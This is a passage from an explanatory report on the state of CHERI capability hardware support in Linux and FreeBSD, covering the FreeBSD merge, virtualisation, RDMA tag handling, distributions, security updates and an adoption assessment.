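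By June, the new kernel could run ordinary FreeBSD programs, and pure-capability programs from CheriBSD passed most tests. But Davis warned that the patches varied in readiness. The working version still differed from official FreeBSD by about 450 commits in 746 files, so the first stage was running late. The FreeBSD project had accepted at least one preparatory change, which uses real pointers in some memory-management functions. Five related patches for copying data with or without tags were in review.

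The working version added 54,895 lines, 16,276 of them generated by software. By April 2025, Codasip's Linux port had added about twice as many lines across more than five times as many files. The comparison is rough because Codasip's total covers nearly every Linux driver.

Davis considers the first two stages low-risk for FreeBSD but expects more disruption from the last two, which would provide the library compartments and revocation that Linux also lacks. According to the timetable, work on compartments should have been under way in December 2026, but no progress report from after June has been found.

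FreeBSD ranks its platforms in tiers, with full support in Tier 1. Under the project's plan, CHERI-RISC-V would start in Tier 2 and Morello in Tier 3, so even a merge would not immediately give CHERI the same support as ordinary x86 and Arm machines.

Linux has no comparable public plan to merge CHERI into the official kernel. The Capable Hub, which has funding from UK Research and Innovation, was building up to a team of eight engineers in March. They work on many CHERI projects, including compilers, test systems and CheriBSD.

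### Booting, virtual machines and containers

An embedded RISC-V board can start CHERI Linux through a fairly short chain of software. The OpenSBI firmware already supports recent versions of the CHERI standard, and the U-Boot boot loader has an early CHERI version. Servers normally use UEFI and ACPI instead, so someone would have to adapt the UEFI loader to pass capabilities to the kernel and get ACPI working in CHERI Linux.

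KVM matters because cloud providers use virtual machines to separate customers. Arm's unfinished CHERI version of KVM supports only Morello, and Randal and colleagues write that nobody had yet considered one for RISC-V. Developers of a RISC-V version would need to know how CHERI works with the hypervisor extension. RISC-V International still called that combination experimental in May because nobody had fully prototyped it.

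Containers are a lighter alternative that package a program with its libraries but share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape. A kernel with good memory safety would make many such attacks harder. Docker and Podman, two widely used container tools, are written in Go. Randal and colleagues say that building them for CHERI would require a version of Go that supports capabilities. Ordinary 64-bit builds of the two tools might run on CHERI Linux, but nobody seems to have reported testing them.

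High-speed networking needs work too. Linux's XDP feature uses eBPF programs to process packets as soon as they arrive, so it depends on CHERI support for eBPF. Some network adapters run eBPF programs on their own processors. Randal and colleagues say those processors should ideally have CHERI too, because part of the system would otherwise be unprotected.

### Why RDMA raises a question about tags

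*Remote direct memory access* (RDMA) lets one server read or write another's memory through the network adapter, without involving the second server's main processor in each transfer. GPU clusters use it, often over InfiniBand, to exchange data quickly. Network messages carry only ordinary bytes, so they don't preserve CHERI's tags.

If a program stores a capability for a 64-byte buffer and a remote server overwrites the eight bytes that hold its address, the RISC-V standard says the write must clear the tag. The program would then fault when it next used the capability.

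If the adapter's write changed the address but left the tag set, the remote server would have forged a capability. The compressed bounds would not prevent this, because changing the upper part of the address also moves the bounds, so the pointer could reach memory chosen by the attacker. A server's memory system therefore has to clear the tag when a device overwrites part of a capability, just as it does when the processor writes ordinary data there.

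Clearing tags is safe but can break software that needs to move valid pointers. In live migration, for example, a host copies a running virtual machine to another server. If the host copied a CHERI guest's memory without its tags, all the guest's pointers would stop working. The hosts would have to send the tags separately and restore them at the other end. Losing tags would not harm most of the data that GPU servers exchange, because it consists of numbers.

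RDMA also allows access to a program's memory without the program's capability. A program registers a buffer with the adapter, and remote servers refer to it by an address and a numerical key. The kernel can check the program's capability at registration, but the capability does not limit later transfers. If the program frees the buffer without cancelling the registration, a remote server could still write to that memory after the allocator has reused it for another object. Revocation would not prevent this, because the adapter does not use a tagged pointer that a sweep could find.

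### Distributions and security updates

A production server needs a distribution whose maintainers test packages together and fix them for years. CHERI Linux has Yocto configurations for building small embedded systems, but Randal and colleagues class a server distribution as research. A server distribution's package manager would need to track which libraries are pure-capability and which are ordinary, because a program can load only libraries of its own kind. CheriBSD handles this by installing the two kinds in separate directories.

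Missing packages can delay even a modest project. In the evaluation that Faily describes, 15 teams from industry and universities spent up to 12 months moving defence-related software to Morello. One team had trouble installing a Python package because nobody had ported NumPy and SciPy, two basic numerical libraries, to CheriBSD. Much AI software also depends on these libraries. Only one of the 15 teams chose Linux, so the evaluation provides little evidence of how Morello Linux would have performed. On a GPU server, the vendor's closed drivers would also have to be rebuilt for capabilities or confined.

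No organisation appears to offer regular security updates for CHERI Linux. The Capable Hub (2026) directs users to a chat channel for support. CheriBSD's July release added a tool that updates a system without reinstalling it, but it came 16 months after the previous release.

CHERI can make late updates less dangerous. Davis describes a test of nginx, a widely used web server, to which organisers of a DARPA competition had added 14 memory-safety flaws without knowing about CHERI. One flaw was in code that did not exist on FreeBSD. CheriBSD blocked the attacks on the other 13, although one could still reveal some information. Ten caused a fault. The other three used freed memory, and CheriBSD contained them through quarantine and revocation. CHERI Linux would probably not stop those three today.

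Operators would still need updates, because a fault often ends the program and an attacker could keep taking a website offline until someone fixed the bug. CHERI also does not correct most mistakes in a program's logic. FreeBSD published 12 security advisories on 9 June 2026. Davis reviewed them quickly and found that CHERI would help with a significant share but not all.

### The CHERI Alliance's adoption assessment

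The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) finds that most organisations using CHERI are still evaluating it, building prototypes or running early pilots. Software is advancing quickly, but most organisations still depend on reprogrammable chips, prototype processors, development boards or early microcontrollers. The main barriers to adoption include a shortage of production chips, incomplete standards, incompatible tools and limited commercial demand.

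Finney (2026) says in *CHERI Adoption Programme* that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology paid for the assessment. The department also supports the FreeBSD merge, and the CHERI Alliance exists to promote the technology. Finney described the aim as an independent view of adoption but also invited the CHERI community to review and endorse the results. The favourable findings on software therefore need some caution. The reported problems with hardware and demand are more convincing because the Alliance has little reason to exaggerate them.

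Finney's interim results listed Linux-capable chips and the wider Linux ecosystem among the five main obstacles, but also listed Linux among the five main areas of progress, mainly because of The Capable Hub and its partners. The final assessment highlights embedded systems, telecoms, critical infrastructure, defence and research for near-term adoption, but not cloud computing or AI data centres.
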